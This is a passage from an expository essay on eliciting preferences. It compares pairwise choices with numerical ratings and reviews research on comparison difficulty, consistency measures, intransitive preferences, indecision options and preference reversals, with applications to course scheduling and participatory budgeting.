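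Shah and colleagues don't report the number of pairs, and the pairs may have overlapped in some tasks. For spelling, distances and piano notes, they placed all the items on one scale, which is only possible if the comparisons link every item to every other, at least indirectly. Five separate pairs that were the same for every worker would not link them, so either the pairs varied between workers or some items appeared in more than one pair. If each item was compared with the next, ten taglines would need nine comparisons at 28 seconds each, and in every task comparing would be faster per answer than giving a number. The age task can't have worked this way, because its comparisons did not link all the photographs.

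Even then, in the task most favourable to comparisons, making one would have taken about 30 percent as long as giving a score. Hudson and Sandholm counted a comparison as a tenth of the effort in their simulation, which looks too low, at least for tasks like these.

The asker cares about the total time it takes to learn enough, and comparing is quicker by that measure only if a few answers will do. Sorting ten taglines can take 22 comparisons, which would last 18 minutes at 50 seconds each, whereas people scored all ten in under six minutes. Later comparisons would go faster as the taglines became familiar, but the average would have to fall below 16 seconds for comparing to be quicker than scoring.

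Comparisons can recover an order more accurately than numerical answers even when only a few people respond. For the three tasks where they could put all the items on one scale, Shah and colleagues repeatedly sampled five people from each version and estimated the true numbers from their answers. They then scored how well the resulting order matched the true one, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. Comparisons scored higher than numerical answers for distances (0.55 against 0.09), piano notes (0.51 against 0.30) and spelling (0.28 against 0.13).

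More surprisingly, comparisons recovered the sizes about as well as numerical answers did, or better. Their average squared error was 0.17 against 0.33 for distances, 0.44 against 0.51 for piano notes and 0.36 against 0.35 for spelling. Before calculating these errors, Shah and colleagues rescaled each set of estimates so that its lowest and highest values matched the true ones, which gave the comparisons end points they couldn't have supplied. The estimates also pooled five people's answers to factual questions, but a school can't learn what one student wants by pooling five students' answers.

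### Ballots for city budgets

Participatory budgeting is closer to choosing a schedule, because voters have to compare things as different as a dog park and a public toilet. In *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting*, Goel, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2020) added optional exercises to real elections in Boston and Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 2015. After casting their official ballots, some voters saw four random pairs of projects and chose the project in each pair that would bring the community more benefit per dollar. The median voter took 14 seconds to compare all four pairs in Boston and 53 seconds in Cambridge. The official ballot took 61 seconds in Boston, where people could approve up to four of 10 projects, and 213 seconds in Cambridge, where they could approve up to six of 23.

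Goel and colleagues conclude that comparisons take less mental effort. That seems right for four comparisons, although voters had just read about the projects and would have been slower otherwise. But four is a small share of the 45 possible pairs in Boston and the 253 in Cambridge. To rank all 23 Cambridge projects, a voter would need at least 75 comparisons in the worst case, which would take more than 16 minutes at the same pace. A city can ask each person for only four because it has thousands of voters and wants to know what they prefer as a group.

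More people also completed the comparisons than completed a "knapsack" ballot, on which voters choose a set of projects that fits within the budget. In Boston, 10 percent completed the comparisons and 7 percent completed the knapsack ballot. In Cambridge, the shares were 40 percent and 30 percent. Voters were assigned to an exercise at random, so this is decent evidence that a few comparisons put fewer people off than a larger task. Neither exercise asked for numbers, so the result doesn't show how many people numerical questions would put off.

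Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023) compared six ballot formats, one of them numerical, in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*. They recruited about 1,800 people on Mechanical Turk and gave each of them a place on the map of an imaginary city and 10 or 20 real project proposals. There were four elections, and about 75 people voted in each combination of election and format. The numerical format asked voters to divide 100 points between the projects. The others asked them to rank the projects by value, rank them by value for money, approve a limited number, approve every project above a threshold, or choose a set that fit the budget (knapsack voting).

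Approving a limited number of projects was fastest, followed by the knapsack and the ranking by value. Points took longer, and ranking by value for money took longest. This seems to contradict Goel and colleagues, who found value-for-money judgements quick. Fairstein and colleagues suggest that the results differ because comparing a few pairs takes less effort than ranking every project, which fits the arithmetic for Cambridge.

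Fairstein and colleagues also tested whether people could remember what they had just done. Three multiple-choice questions asked what the task had been, which project had not been on the list, and which project the person had chosen or put first. On average 58 of 75 people passed. Those who had ranked projects did best and those who had divided points did worst, which Fairstein and colleagues take as further evidence that giving numbers is hard. But the questions test attention and memory, and someone who divided the points according to her preferences can still forget which project got the most, particularly if several got similar amounts.

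People rated the points ballot as quite easy, despite the extra time and the failed checks. Fairstein and colleagues believe the slow voting supports the view that asking voters for numerical utilities is generally not feasible, but that goes too far, since most people managed it and few seem to have minded. *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023) summarizes the same experiment more cautiously and reports that every format except ranking by value for money took a similar amount of time.

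Reported effort can change from one experiment to the next, even when the teams overlap and the formats are similar. In *Efficiency and Usability of Participatory Budgeting Methods*, Benadè, Itzhak and colleagues asked more than 1,200 people which of ten items they would take to a desert island. Approving five items was again the fastest format. But people's ratings generally favoured ranking by value for money, which they considered the most expressive format, and they considered approval the least expressive. In the experiment by Fairstein and colleagues, people rated approval the most expressive and ranking by value for money the least.

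One possible reason is that the desert-island participants who gave ratings had also divided 100 points among the items, so they could see how much an approval ballot left out. The people voting on city projects had used only one format. If this explanation is right, people's ratings of how well a question captures their preferences depend partly on which other questions they have seen.

Benadè and colleagues measured error by checking whether a person's vote agreed with the points she gave. Approval did best, but its test was also the easiest. Approving five of ten items implies only that each of the five is worth at least as much as each of the others. A full ranking also orders the items within each group, where many are close in value, so it has more chances to conflict with the points. As at Wharton, you can't tell from a conflict which of the two answers was wrong.

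These experiments suggest that ranking projects is somewhat quicker than dividing points between them, and that people who rank them pay closer attention. Neither experiment asked people to choose between just two options, so they can't show that choosing between two whole bundles is easier than scoring the items inside them.

### What makes a comparison hard

Boston voters took less than four seconds per comparison, while people comparing taglines may have taken 50 seconds. Because the times vary so much, it is more useful to ask which comparisons are hard than how hard comparisons are in general.

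People choose more slowly and less reliably when two options are nearly equal in value, but closeness in value doesn't fully explain why a comparison is hard. If two phone plans are identical except that one costs five cents less, they are almost equal in value, yet the choice is easy. Shubatt and Yang argue in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024, latest version October 2026) that difficulty also depends on how much a person has to give up on one feature to gain on another.

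In their model, a comparison between *x* and *y* gets easier as the ratio

|*v*(*x*) − *v*(*y*)| / *d*(*x*, *y*)

goes up. The top is the difference in value between the options, and the bottom is a distance that measures how dissimilar their features are. So for a given difference in value, similar options are easier to compare. Comparisons are easiest when one option is at least as good in every respect.

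Shubatt and Yang illustrate the idea with phone plans. Plan A costs $11 a month plus $3.45 per gigabyte, plan B costs $32 plus $1.60, and plan C costs $10.95 plus $4.45. Someone who uses 11.35 gigabytes a month would pay about $50 on either A or B and about $61 on C, so A and B are better than C by the same amount, $11.30. Yet it is obvious that A is better than C, because its monthly fee is only five cents higher and each gigabyte costs a dollar less. To see that B is better than C, she has to know how much data she uses and do some arithmetic.

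A simple distance between two plans is the sum of their fee differences in dollars, regardless of which plan is better on each fee. Between A and C, the differences are $0.05 and $11.35, so the ratio is 11.30/11.40, or 0.99. Between B and C, they are $21.05 and $32.35, so the ratio is 11.30/53.40, or 0.21. If one plan were better on both fees, the ratio would be 1, however small the saving.

Shubatt and Yang tested the model on large sets of choices between goods with several features, between lotteries, and between payments at different dates. When they repeated a question, people were 15 percentage points more likely to answer inconsistently at the highest level of tradeoff complexity than at the lowest. People also took longer over the complex choices, felt less sure and made more errors against a benchmark. How close the options were in value could not fully explain these effects. But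 for goods with several features, the experimenters told people what each feature was worth, so people only had to add up known values. A student choosing courses also has to work out what the values are.

This matters for the assumption that direct choices are a good standard for judging numbers. At Wharton, the numbers failed most often when each schedule had some better courses than the other, and Shubatt and Yang would expect students to choose less reliably between such schedules. If students would have reversed 10 percent of their choices on the easier pairs and 25 percent on the harder ones when asked again, and errors are independent, then about 5 and 15 percent of the choices were wrong. After allowing for these errors, the numbers would still have misranked about 6 percent of the easier pairs and 25 percent of the harder ones. So unreliable choices could explain part of the difference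 between easier and harder pairs, but probably not most of it.

Difficulty also affects the two kinds of answer differently. In Shubatt and Yang's model, a hard choice between two options makes people less consistent without pushing them towards either one. An interviewer can also measure how much someone values a lottery by showing her a list of prices and asking at which one she would rather have the money. If the lottery is hard to compare with the prices, her answer tends to drift towards the middle of the list. Asking many times would average out the inconsistency but not the drift. Course ratings don't come from price lists, so this bias may not apply to them, but it is a reason to worry that errors in numbers are less random than errors in choices.

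Under the model, two schedules should be much easier to compare when they share most of their courses. Suppose two five-course schedules share four courses, and the fifth is worth 80 points in one and 60 in the other. If each course is a feature that a schedule either has or lacks, the value difference is 20, the distance is 140 and the ratio is 1/7. If the schedules instead share no courses and are worth 360 and 340 points, the difference is still 20, but the distance is 700 and the ratio is 1/35. The student now has to think about ten courses instead of two. Shubatt and Yang didn't study bundles like these, and students may have shortcuts, such as looking for the one course they can't stand, but the second comparison is probably still harder.

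An asker could keep the effort low by showing only schedules that overlap heavily, but each answer would then be about only a couple of courses. In the extreme case, a comparison is so easy that the asker already knows the answer and learns nothing from it. Foschini and colleagues had this problem when they asked people to compare explanations of Sudoku steps, because the standard method for choosing pairs often produced one explanation that was no better than the other in any respect. They changed the method so that each explanation has some advantage over the other, which makes the answers more informative and, if Shubatt and Yang are right, the questions harder.

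## Checking comparison answers for repeatability and cycles

An asker can check whether a person's comparisons are consistent. The easiest way is to ask some questions twice, swapping the options the second time in case the person favours one side of the screen. The asker can then look for cycles, in which the person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so no ranking fits all the answers.

### Repeated pairs

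Repeating a question is of little use if the person just remembers her first answer, so other questions should come in between. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) mixed irrelevant gambles with the ones he was studying. He showed his subjects each pair four times per session, but afterwards they weren't sure whether he had repeated any.

Repeating one question per person is enough to estimate the average error rate of a large group, as with the 17 changed answers at Wharton, but it provides very little information about any individual. A person who gets 8 percent of answers wrong changes about one repeated answer in seven, while someone who answers at random changes half. Repeating five pairs and excluding everyone who changes three or more answers removes about 3 percent of the careful people but only half of the random ones.

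When a pair is repeated with the options on the same sides, someone who always clicks on the left looks perfectly consistent, but she changes every answer if the options swap sides. A changed answer on a swapped pair means the person chose the same side twice. Ordinary mistakes should produce about as many double lefts as double rights, so a large imbalance suggests a habit of favouring one side. Tversky randomised the sides, which stops such a habit from helping any particular option but doesn't reveal it.

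### Counting cycles

An asker will never see a cycle if she sorts the options without asking about redundant pairs. Once someone has preferred A to B and B to C, she assumes they prefer A to C and never asks. To look for cycles, she has to pick a small set of options and ask about every pair in it.

The usual measure is the coefficient of consistency, which Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed in 1940. *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024), a study of where people like labels to appear on maps, uses it to check whether each participant can judge reliably. The coefficient is

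ζ = 1 − *T*/*T*max

where *T* is the number of cyclic triples in a person's answers and *T*max is the largest number possible. For *n* options, *T*max is (*n*³ − *n*)/24 if *n* is odd and (*n*³ − 4*n*)/24 if *n* is even. A coefficient of 1 means no cycles, and 0 means as many as possible.

Suppose a student compares every pair of five schedules, and the schedules win 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 of their comparisons. The five schedules form ten triples. In each triple without a cycle, exactly one schedule beats the other two. A schedule with *w* wins does this in *w*(*w*−1)/2 triples, so 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 7 triples have no cycle and the other three are cyclic. With five schedules, at most five triples can be cyclic, so the student's coefficient is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

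The three comparisons in a triple can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so random answers would make a quarter of the triples cyclic on average. That is 2.5 triples and a coefficient of 0.5, so this student's answers are no more consistent than random ones.

However, she may have made only one mistake. Suppose her true ranking is A, B, C, D, E, and she follows it in nine comparisons but picks E over A in the tenth. A and B then have three wins, C has two, and D and E have one each, as in the example. That one answer makes every triple containing both A and E cyclic. If she had instead picked C over A, there would be only one cyclic triple and her coefficient would be 0.8. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give a more extreme example with 102 options, where reversing one pair creates either one cycle or 100, depending on the pair.

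This doesn't show that the student was careful, because ten comparisons are too few to separate careful answers from random ones. With five options, coin flips fit some ranking with at most one exception 59 percent of the time and produce no cycles 12 percent of the time. With seven options and 21 comparisons, coin flips avoid cycles only about once in 400 attempts. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) finds in simulations that counting cyclic triples often fails to detect inconsistency, because the method covers only three options at a time.

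The coefficient is more useful as a warning that a ranking may depend on the method used to produce it. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) explains that any method that turns comparisons into a ranking has to override at least one answer in each cycle. The more cycles there are, the more the ranking depends on the method.

Repeating pairs helps the asker interpret cycles. If a person has a fixed ranking and makes independent mistakes at the same rate *e* on every pair, her answer to a repeated pair changes with probability 2*e*(1−*e*), and a triple is cyclic with half that probability, *e*(1−*e*). At Wharton's rate of 14.8 percent changed answers, about 7 percent of triples should be cyclic. People usually make fewer mistakes when options are far apart in their ranking, which should make cycles even rarer. If there are clearly more cycles than this, either the person's ranking is changing during the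 session or her preferences are cyclic.

### Do preferences run in circles?

Tversky set out to produce real cycles. He used five gambles, from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, with the chance rising by 1/24 and the prize falling by 25 cents at each step. Subjects saw the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the shaded part of a disc, so small differences in the chance were hard to see. He expected that when two gambles were neighbours, some people would ignore the difference in chance and pick the larger prize, but that when the gambles were far apart, the same people would pick the better chance.

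Tversky screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight whose answers in a short first session fitted this prediction. These eight then compared each of the ten pairs 20 times over five weeks. The first student preferred the larger prize in 75 to 85 percent of choices between neighbouring gambles, but in only 15 percent of choices between the two extreme gambles. Tversky treated a gamble as preferred if the student chose it more than half the time, and by this definition six of the eight had cyclic preferences. He considered the cycles statistically significant for five of them.

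In a second experiment, 15 students chose between college applicants described by their intellect, emotional stability and social skills. About 31 percent of triples were cyclic, compared with the 20 percent Tversky expected if the students had transitive preferences but answered with some noise. None of the students had noticed their cycles, and a few insisted they couldn't have had any.

Regenwetter and colleagues reply that a person's majority choices can form a cycle even if the person never has a cyclic preference. Their example is a professor who always meets a student at the place nearest to her classroom. She teaches in three different buildings on three different days, so she ranks meeting places A, B and C in the order ABC on one day, BCA on another and CAB on the third. Her preferences are transitive at any given moment, but over the term she chooses A over B, B over C and C over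 A two thirds of the time each.

Their test looks for choice frequencies that no mixture of rankings could produce. Call Tversky's $5.00, $4.50 and $4.00 gambles *a*, *c* and *e*. The first student chose *a* over *c* 70 percent of the time and *c* over *e* 60 percent of the time. If every answer followed some ranking, then *a* was above *c* and *c* above *e* at the same time in at least 30 percent of cases, because 70 and 60 add up to 130. In all of those cases *a* was also above *e*, so he should have chosen *a* over *e* at least 30 percent of the time. In general, the frequencies must satisfy

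*P*(*x*,*y*) + *P*(*y*,*z*) − *P*(*x*,*z*) ≤ 1

for every three options, where *P*(*x*,*y*) is how often the person chooses *x* over *y*. The professor's frequencies add up to exactly 1, so she passes.

The student fails, because he chose *a* over *e* only 15 percent of the time. But that is three choices out of 20 instead of six, and a gap this size could be chance. Regenwetter and colleagues found that six of Tversky's eight students broke at least one of these limits, but only one did so by a statistically significant amount. They then ran a similar experiment with three sets of gambles on 18 unscreened students. One student broke the limits significantly, in two of the sets.

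This is good evidence that Tversky's data don't prove what he thought they did. But passing the test doesn't mean that a person's answers are usable, because someone who flips a coin every time also passes. In one set of gambles, two of the 18 students had 51 and 55 cyclic triples out of 200, where random answers would average 50, yet neither student broke the limits significantly. Their choices may have come from transitive preferences that kept changing, but an asker couldn't get a reliable ranking from them.

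The test can also miss real cycles. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, imagines someone who makes the same three comparisons in 100 rounds. In 66 rounds she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and in the other 34 she reverses all three answers. Every round is cyclic, but she passes because her overall frequencies are almost the same as the professor's. Birnbaum looks instead at which answers occur together in the same round, and estimates error rates by repeating each pair within the round. His method assumes preferences stay fixed during a round. He still agreed with Regenwetter and colleagues that the evidence for cyclic preferences was "underwhelming". Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, had 220 people judge each problem four times and found violations of transitivity at a rate of only about 3 percent.

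The two sides also disagree about whether a person's repeated answers are independent, as the test requires. Birnbaum presented evidence that they aren't, and Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) objected in *Reply* that his statistical tests had unknown false alarm rates.

More recent work finds better evidence of real cycles. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries in which A will probably pay more than B, B more than C and C more than A, so always picking the likely winner produces a cycle. For some of these lotteries, a cycle was the most common pattern of answers. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reanalysed Tversky's experiment and four replications. Models that predict cycles in majority choices fitted best for two thirds of the participants whose behaviour those models could make predictions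 about.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used response times to distinguish cycles in people's preferences from cycles caused by mistakes. People tend to answer quickly when they have a clear preference, so if mistakes caused a cycle, at least one of its choices should usually be slow. They counted a preference as established only if, for every time limit, the same option was chosen more often among the answers given within that limit. Among the sequences of gambles for which they could establish every preference, an average of 19 percent formed cycles in one data set and 14 percent in the other.

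They say this settles the debate, but that seems too strong. Their theorem applies to a person's true choice frequencies, which they had to estimate from 12 to 48 answers per pair. In one of their examples of a real cycle, the person chose the "preferred" lottery 60 percent of the time in one pair and 65 percent in another, so chance could have produced some of the cycles.

Real cycles probably exist, but in most of these experiments researchers chose gambles that seemed likely to produce them. A cycle in someone's answers about ordinary schedules is more likely to come from a mistake or a change of mind. A real cycle would be more likely in a chain of schedules where each has a slightly better professor and a slightly earlier start than the one before. A student might ignore the lost sleep at every step and then refuse to swap the first schedule for the last.

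### What a forced choice hides

Regenwetter and colleagues recommend against forced choices in this kind of research, because a forced choice hides whether a person finds two options equally good or can't compare them. One way to tell is to improve one option slightly. If a student is indifferent between two schedules, moving a class in one of them to a nicer room should make her prefer that schedule. If she can't decide between a schedule that helps her career and one that she would enjoy, a nicer room probably won't decide it for her.

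People may also want to give different answers when a question is repeated. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked people to choose between lotteries and paid them for one randomly selected round. When the same question came up three times with others in between, 90 percent of people changed their answer to at least one question. When the question appeared three times in a row and the instructions had told them it would, 71 percent still changed an answer, which makes mistakes or changing tastes a less likely explanation. When they could pay a small fee to let a simulated coin decide, 29 percent did so at least once.

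People did this almost only when neither lottery was clearly better. Most of those who varied their answers said afterwards that they had done so deliberately, typically describing it as hedging. Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that deliberate randomizing was the main reason for changed answers in their experiment, though they acknowledge that tastes might change even between consecutive questions.

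Other researchers disagree about why people mix. Adeney designed an experiment to separate the explanations. *Motivating Mixtures*, which presents the results, attributes most mixing to ordinary randomness in choice and only a small share to incomplete preferences. However, *Difficult Decisions* reports that people whose choices suggest incomplete preferences are also more likely to randomize deliberately.

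Hedging makes more sense when one of several answers will determine a payment than when a student answers hypothetical questions about schedules. But hedging isn't limited to lotteries. When Agranov and Ortoleva asked some people the same question three times about dividing money between participants, 42 percent varied their answers. An asker who treats every changed answer as an error will therefore overestimate how careless people are. Announcing the repeats may increase this overestimate, since it lets people hedge.

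### Adding an "equal" or "can't say" button

Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, tested what happens when people don't have to choose. They showed students sets of two to five headsets with similar prices but different features. Some students had to pick one from every set, while others could select "I'm not choosing now". One in four students won the headset they finally chose from a randomly selected set. A winner who had postponed that choice lost £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second. One who had picked a headset and then changed her mind lost £4 or £6.

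The students who could postpone were generally more consistent when they did choose than the students who had to choose. Among those who had to choose, students who scored as indecisive on a personality questionnaire were more likely to be inconsistent. The difference between the two groups seemed to shrink over the session, perhaps because having to choose made people work out what they liked.

*Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) found a similar effect with money gambles. About 40 percent of people said at least once, but not often, that they couldn't rank two options. People were more inconsistent and reversed their choices more often when the experimenters made them choose. The paper also found indirect signs of incomplete preferences in up to 98 percent of people, so most of those who can't compare some options may never say so.

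These results could come from people skipping the questions they would have answered unreliably, so they don't show that the button makes people think more clearly. Skipping is still useful to an asker who would otherwise treat a guess as a preference. But it leaves her with fewer comparisons, and the missing ones are mostly between options that are close or hard to compare, where she is less able to predict for herself which schedule a student would prefer.

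Another drawback is that the button makes it easy to avoid choosing. Costa-Gomes and colleagues discouraged this by charging for postponed choices, which a school can't easily do. In their first experiment, they used a simpler method to discourage false claims of indifference. After choosing between two headsets, students could say they found both equally good, but the computer would then pick one for them at random. Students who preferred one headset therefore had a reason not to say this. A school could do the same by treating "equal" as permission to assign either schedule.

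The button also complicates the count of cycles. If a student says that A equals B and B equals C but prefers A to C, no ranking fits her answers, even if ties are allowed. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) extends Kendall and Babington Smith's measure to such cases. With four options, the maximum number of inconsistent triples rises from two to four, so scores from forms with and without the button aren't directly comparable. Some of these triples are reasonable, because two differences too small to notice can add up to one that matters.

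"Equal" and "can't say" should be separate buttons. A student who finds two schedules equal has finished deciding, but one who can't compare them might be able to after reading the course descriptions. Costa-Gomes and colleagues suggest letting people return to such questions after thinking about them. If the school needs an answer to every question, it can make students choose and then ask how sure they are. Wharton's strength ratings partly did this, but a student with no preference still had to report a slight one.

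## When stated values and choices contradict each other

A person's comparisons can be repeatable and free of cycles, yet the numbers they give the same options can rank them in the opposite order. Psychologists call these contradictions preference reversals if they mostly run in one predictable direction. Researchers have found them mainly with bets, because a bet has only a few features and an experimenter can vary each one separately.

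### A likely prize and a large one

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets. In one pair, the first bet gave a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The second gave a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs were almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted that many people would choose the first bet, which was more likely to win, but put a higher price on the second, which had the larger prize.

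In their first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair, did other work for about an hour, and then named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each bet. They chose the likely bet about half the time. In 83 percent of those cases, they asked a higher price for the long shot. Two further experiments changed the kind of price and the stakes. Each percentage in the table is a share of the cases in which people had chosen the bet named first.

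| Prices and stakes | People | Chose likely bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced likely bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 173 | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 66 | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real bets | 14 | 56% | 11% |

In the third experiment, each of the 14 men made every choice and named every price three times. Before his final answer, the experimenter reminded him of the first two and invited him to reconsider. Eleven of the men still chose one bet but put a higher price on the other at least once. One student, whose interview Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, chose a near-certain 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of 1,600 all three times. He priced the first bet at 400 points every time and the second at 500, 650 and 550. Asking him each question twice would have suggested that both his choices and his prices were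 reliable, even though they contradicted each other.

Random mistakes can't easily explain this, because they should produce reversals in both directions. They could produce a lopsided pattern if one task were noisier than the other and most people truly preferred the same bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic allowed for that by giving choices and prices separate error rates and solving for *p*, the probability that a person truly prefers the likely bet. No value of *p* fits the results of any of the three experiments, because *p*(1−*p*) would have to be at least 0.27 and it can't exceed 0.25.

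Indifference doesn't explain these contradictions either. In the first experiment, people rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, from 1 to 4. Those who chose the likely bet gave an average rating of 3.10 when their prices later contradicted the choice and 3.06 when their prices agreed with it. The Wharton students' contradictions, by contrast, were much more common when the student's preference was slight, as you would expect if ordinary error in close cases caused most of them.

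Lichtenstein and Slovic also tried to talk people out of their reversals, using what economists call a money pump. Given the student's final prices of 550 and 400 points, the experimenter sells him the long shot for 550, lets him swap it for the likely bet, which he says he prefers, and buys that back for 400. The student has then lost 150 points and again owns neither bet, so the experimenter can repeat the cycle. Of the 11 people interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing about the money pump, and two refused to change anything.

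Economists were suspicious of the effect, and Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, describe their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed ways the effect could be an artefact, including weak incentives, confusion about selling prices, and subjects' suspicion of psychologists, and designed the experiments to rule these out. They still found the effect. Among students who had chosen the likely bet, 56 percent priced the long shot higher when nothing was at stake, and 70 percent did so when they played for real money. The opposite reversal stayed below 15 percent in both groups.

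In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1973) still found preference reversals among experienced gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, including for bets that lose money on average.

### What goes wrong with the prices

A reversal has at least three possible causes. The person may overprice the long shot, underprice the likely bet, or have cyclic preferences that no set of prices could represent. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated these causes in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990) by adding a sure amount of money to each pair.

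Suppose a woman chooses the likely bet over the long shot but prices the likely bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $5. The experimenter also asks her to choose between each bet and $4 in cash. If she takes the cash over the long shot, she has overpriced the long shot, because she said it was worth $5 but gave it up for $4. If she takes the likely bet over the cash, she has underpriced the likely bet. But if she takes the long shot over the cash and the cash over the likely bet, her three choices form a cycle.

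About 66 percent of the reversals this test could classify came from overpricing the long shot alone, 6 percent from underpricing the likely bet alone, and 18 percent from both. Only 10 percent were cycles. Some economists had argued that the payment method usually used to elicit prices could lead people with steady preferences to misstate them. Tversky and colleagues therefore used the prices only to decide which of two bets a person would play, and the reversals still occurred.

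The leading explanation for overpricing is that people give more weight to a feature when it is in the same units as the answer, and the prize and the price are both in dollars. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people start with the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the chance of winning and the possible loss, but don't adjust enough. A likely prize of $4 needs hardly any adjustment, while an unlikely prize of $16 needs a lot. In their first experiment, selling prices for the long shots averaged $3.56 above the bets' expected value, while prices for the likely bets averaged 7 cents below it.

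Their second experiment gives more direct evidence, because it used 49 pairs of bets with varying prizes and losses. The larger the long shot's prize was relative to the other prize, the more often people priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the ratio made no difference to which bet they chose. People chose the likely bet 73 percent of the time when the long shot had the larger possible loss and 34 percent when it had the smaller one, but the difference in losses did not affect which bet they priced higher. When asked about his price for a bet with a 7 in 36 chance of winning, one man admitted he hadn't been thinking about the odds at all.

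If matching units cause the overpricing, prizes that aren't money should reduce it. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky (1990) tested this in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice* with prizes such as a dinner for two or a week's pass to the local cinemas. Reversals fell by nearly half. Reversals also occur without gambling. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman offered people payments at different dates, such as $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. People chose the earlier payment 74 percent of the time and put a higher price on the later one 75 percent of the time.

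A school that asks students to rate seminars in points instead of dollars should avoid part of the problem, because students have no dollar amount to start from. But if the form shows each professor's teaching score out of 100 and asks for a rating out of 100, the units match again, and a student might give the teaching score too much weight.

### Choices have a bias of their own

Choices, like prices, can give some features too much weight. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) described two road safety programmes for a country with about 600 traffic deaths a year. One would cut deaths to 500 and cost $55 million, and the other would cut them to 570 and cost $12 million. Two thirds of people chose the first, which saves 70 more lives for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 per life.

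Other people saw the same programmes with one of the four numbers missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Someone who thinks the first programme should cost $40 million to match the second implicitly prefers the second when the first costs $55 million. By this measure, only about 4 percent preferred the programme that saved more lives.

Tversky and colleagues' explanation is that people need a reason for a choice, and "it saves more lives" is a good one, whereas filling in a number forces them to trade one feature off against the other. They call this the prominence effect: the more important feature influences people's choices more than the numbers they give. The experiment doesn't establish which answer is better. The choosers may have ignored the cost, or the people filling in numbers may have lost sight of the lives while doing arithmetic.

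*Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* (Fischer and Hawkins, 1993) reports that people favoured the option that was better on the most important feature more often when they chose or said how strongly they preferred one option than when they filled in missing values or gave amounts of money. Ratings fell in between. This suggests that course ratings would contradict choices less often than dollar values would, but more often than a second set of choices would.

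For students, the prominent feature might be a single course. A student who picks the schedule with the famous negotiation class without thinking much about the other four courses gives that class more weight in her choice than in her ratings. Budish and Kessler would count this as a contradiction and attribute it to inaccurate ratings. Nobody has tested whether this happens with schedules.

### Seen alone and seen side by side

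One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's subjects said his view of the long shot changed when he priced it "because it wasn't being compared with something". This explanation concerns how many options a person sees rather than what kind of answer they give.

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine they were music majors looking for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one of them offered an average of $24 for the new-looking dictionary and $20 for the torn one, according to Read the Sequences, a website that retells the experiment. Students who saw both offered $19 for the new-looking dictionary and $27 for the torn one. The $4 difference when students saw only one dictionary could be chance, but the change in that difference when they saw both was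 highly significant.

Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to judge without a comparison. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. Someone who sees only one dictionary therefore judges it mainly by its cover, while someone who sees both notices that one has twice as many entries.

Hsee's experiment with CD players supports this explanation, because the reversal disappeared once people knew how much distortion varied among players. One player held 20 discs, and the other held only five but had less distortion, 0.003 percent against 0.01 percent. Students who saw only one player offered $256 for the 20-disc player and $212 for the one with better sound. Students who saw both offered $204 and $228. Hsee then told another group that distortion ranged from 0.002 percent in the best players to 0.012 percent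 in the worst. This group offered more for the player with better sound whether they saw one player ($222 against $177) or both ($222 against $186).

*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes an experiment in which 294 students rated a foreign applicant's potential from 0 to 10, based on her score in an unfamiliar exam. Students who knew only that higher scores were better gave her an average of 5.1 if she had scored 1,100 and 5.8 if she had scored 1,400. When students also knew that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400, the averages were 3.0 and 8.3. Without the range, the ratings were almost useless for telling applicants apart, although anyone comparing the two scores could have said that 1,400 was better.

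Some of these mistakes are hard to defend as a matter of taste. Hsee (1998) found that people valued a dinnerware set with 24 intact pieces more than a set with the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) gives a similar example with baseball cards, where ten valuable cards seem worth more than ten valuable cards plus three lesser ones. Both effects reverse when people see the options together. Vonasch and colleagues (2023) repeated three of Hsee's experiments with about 400 people and again found that people valued the lesser option more when they saw each option alone. They found weaker evidence that people prefer the greater option when they see both together.

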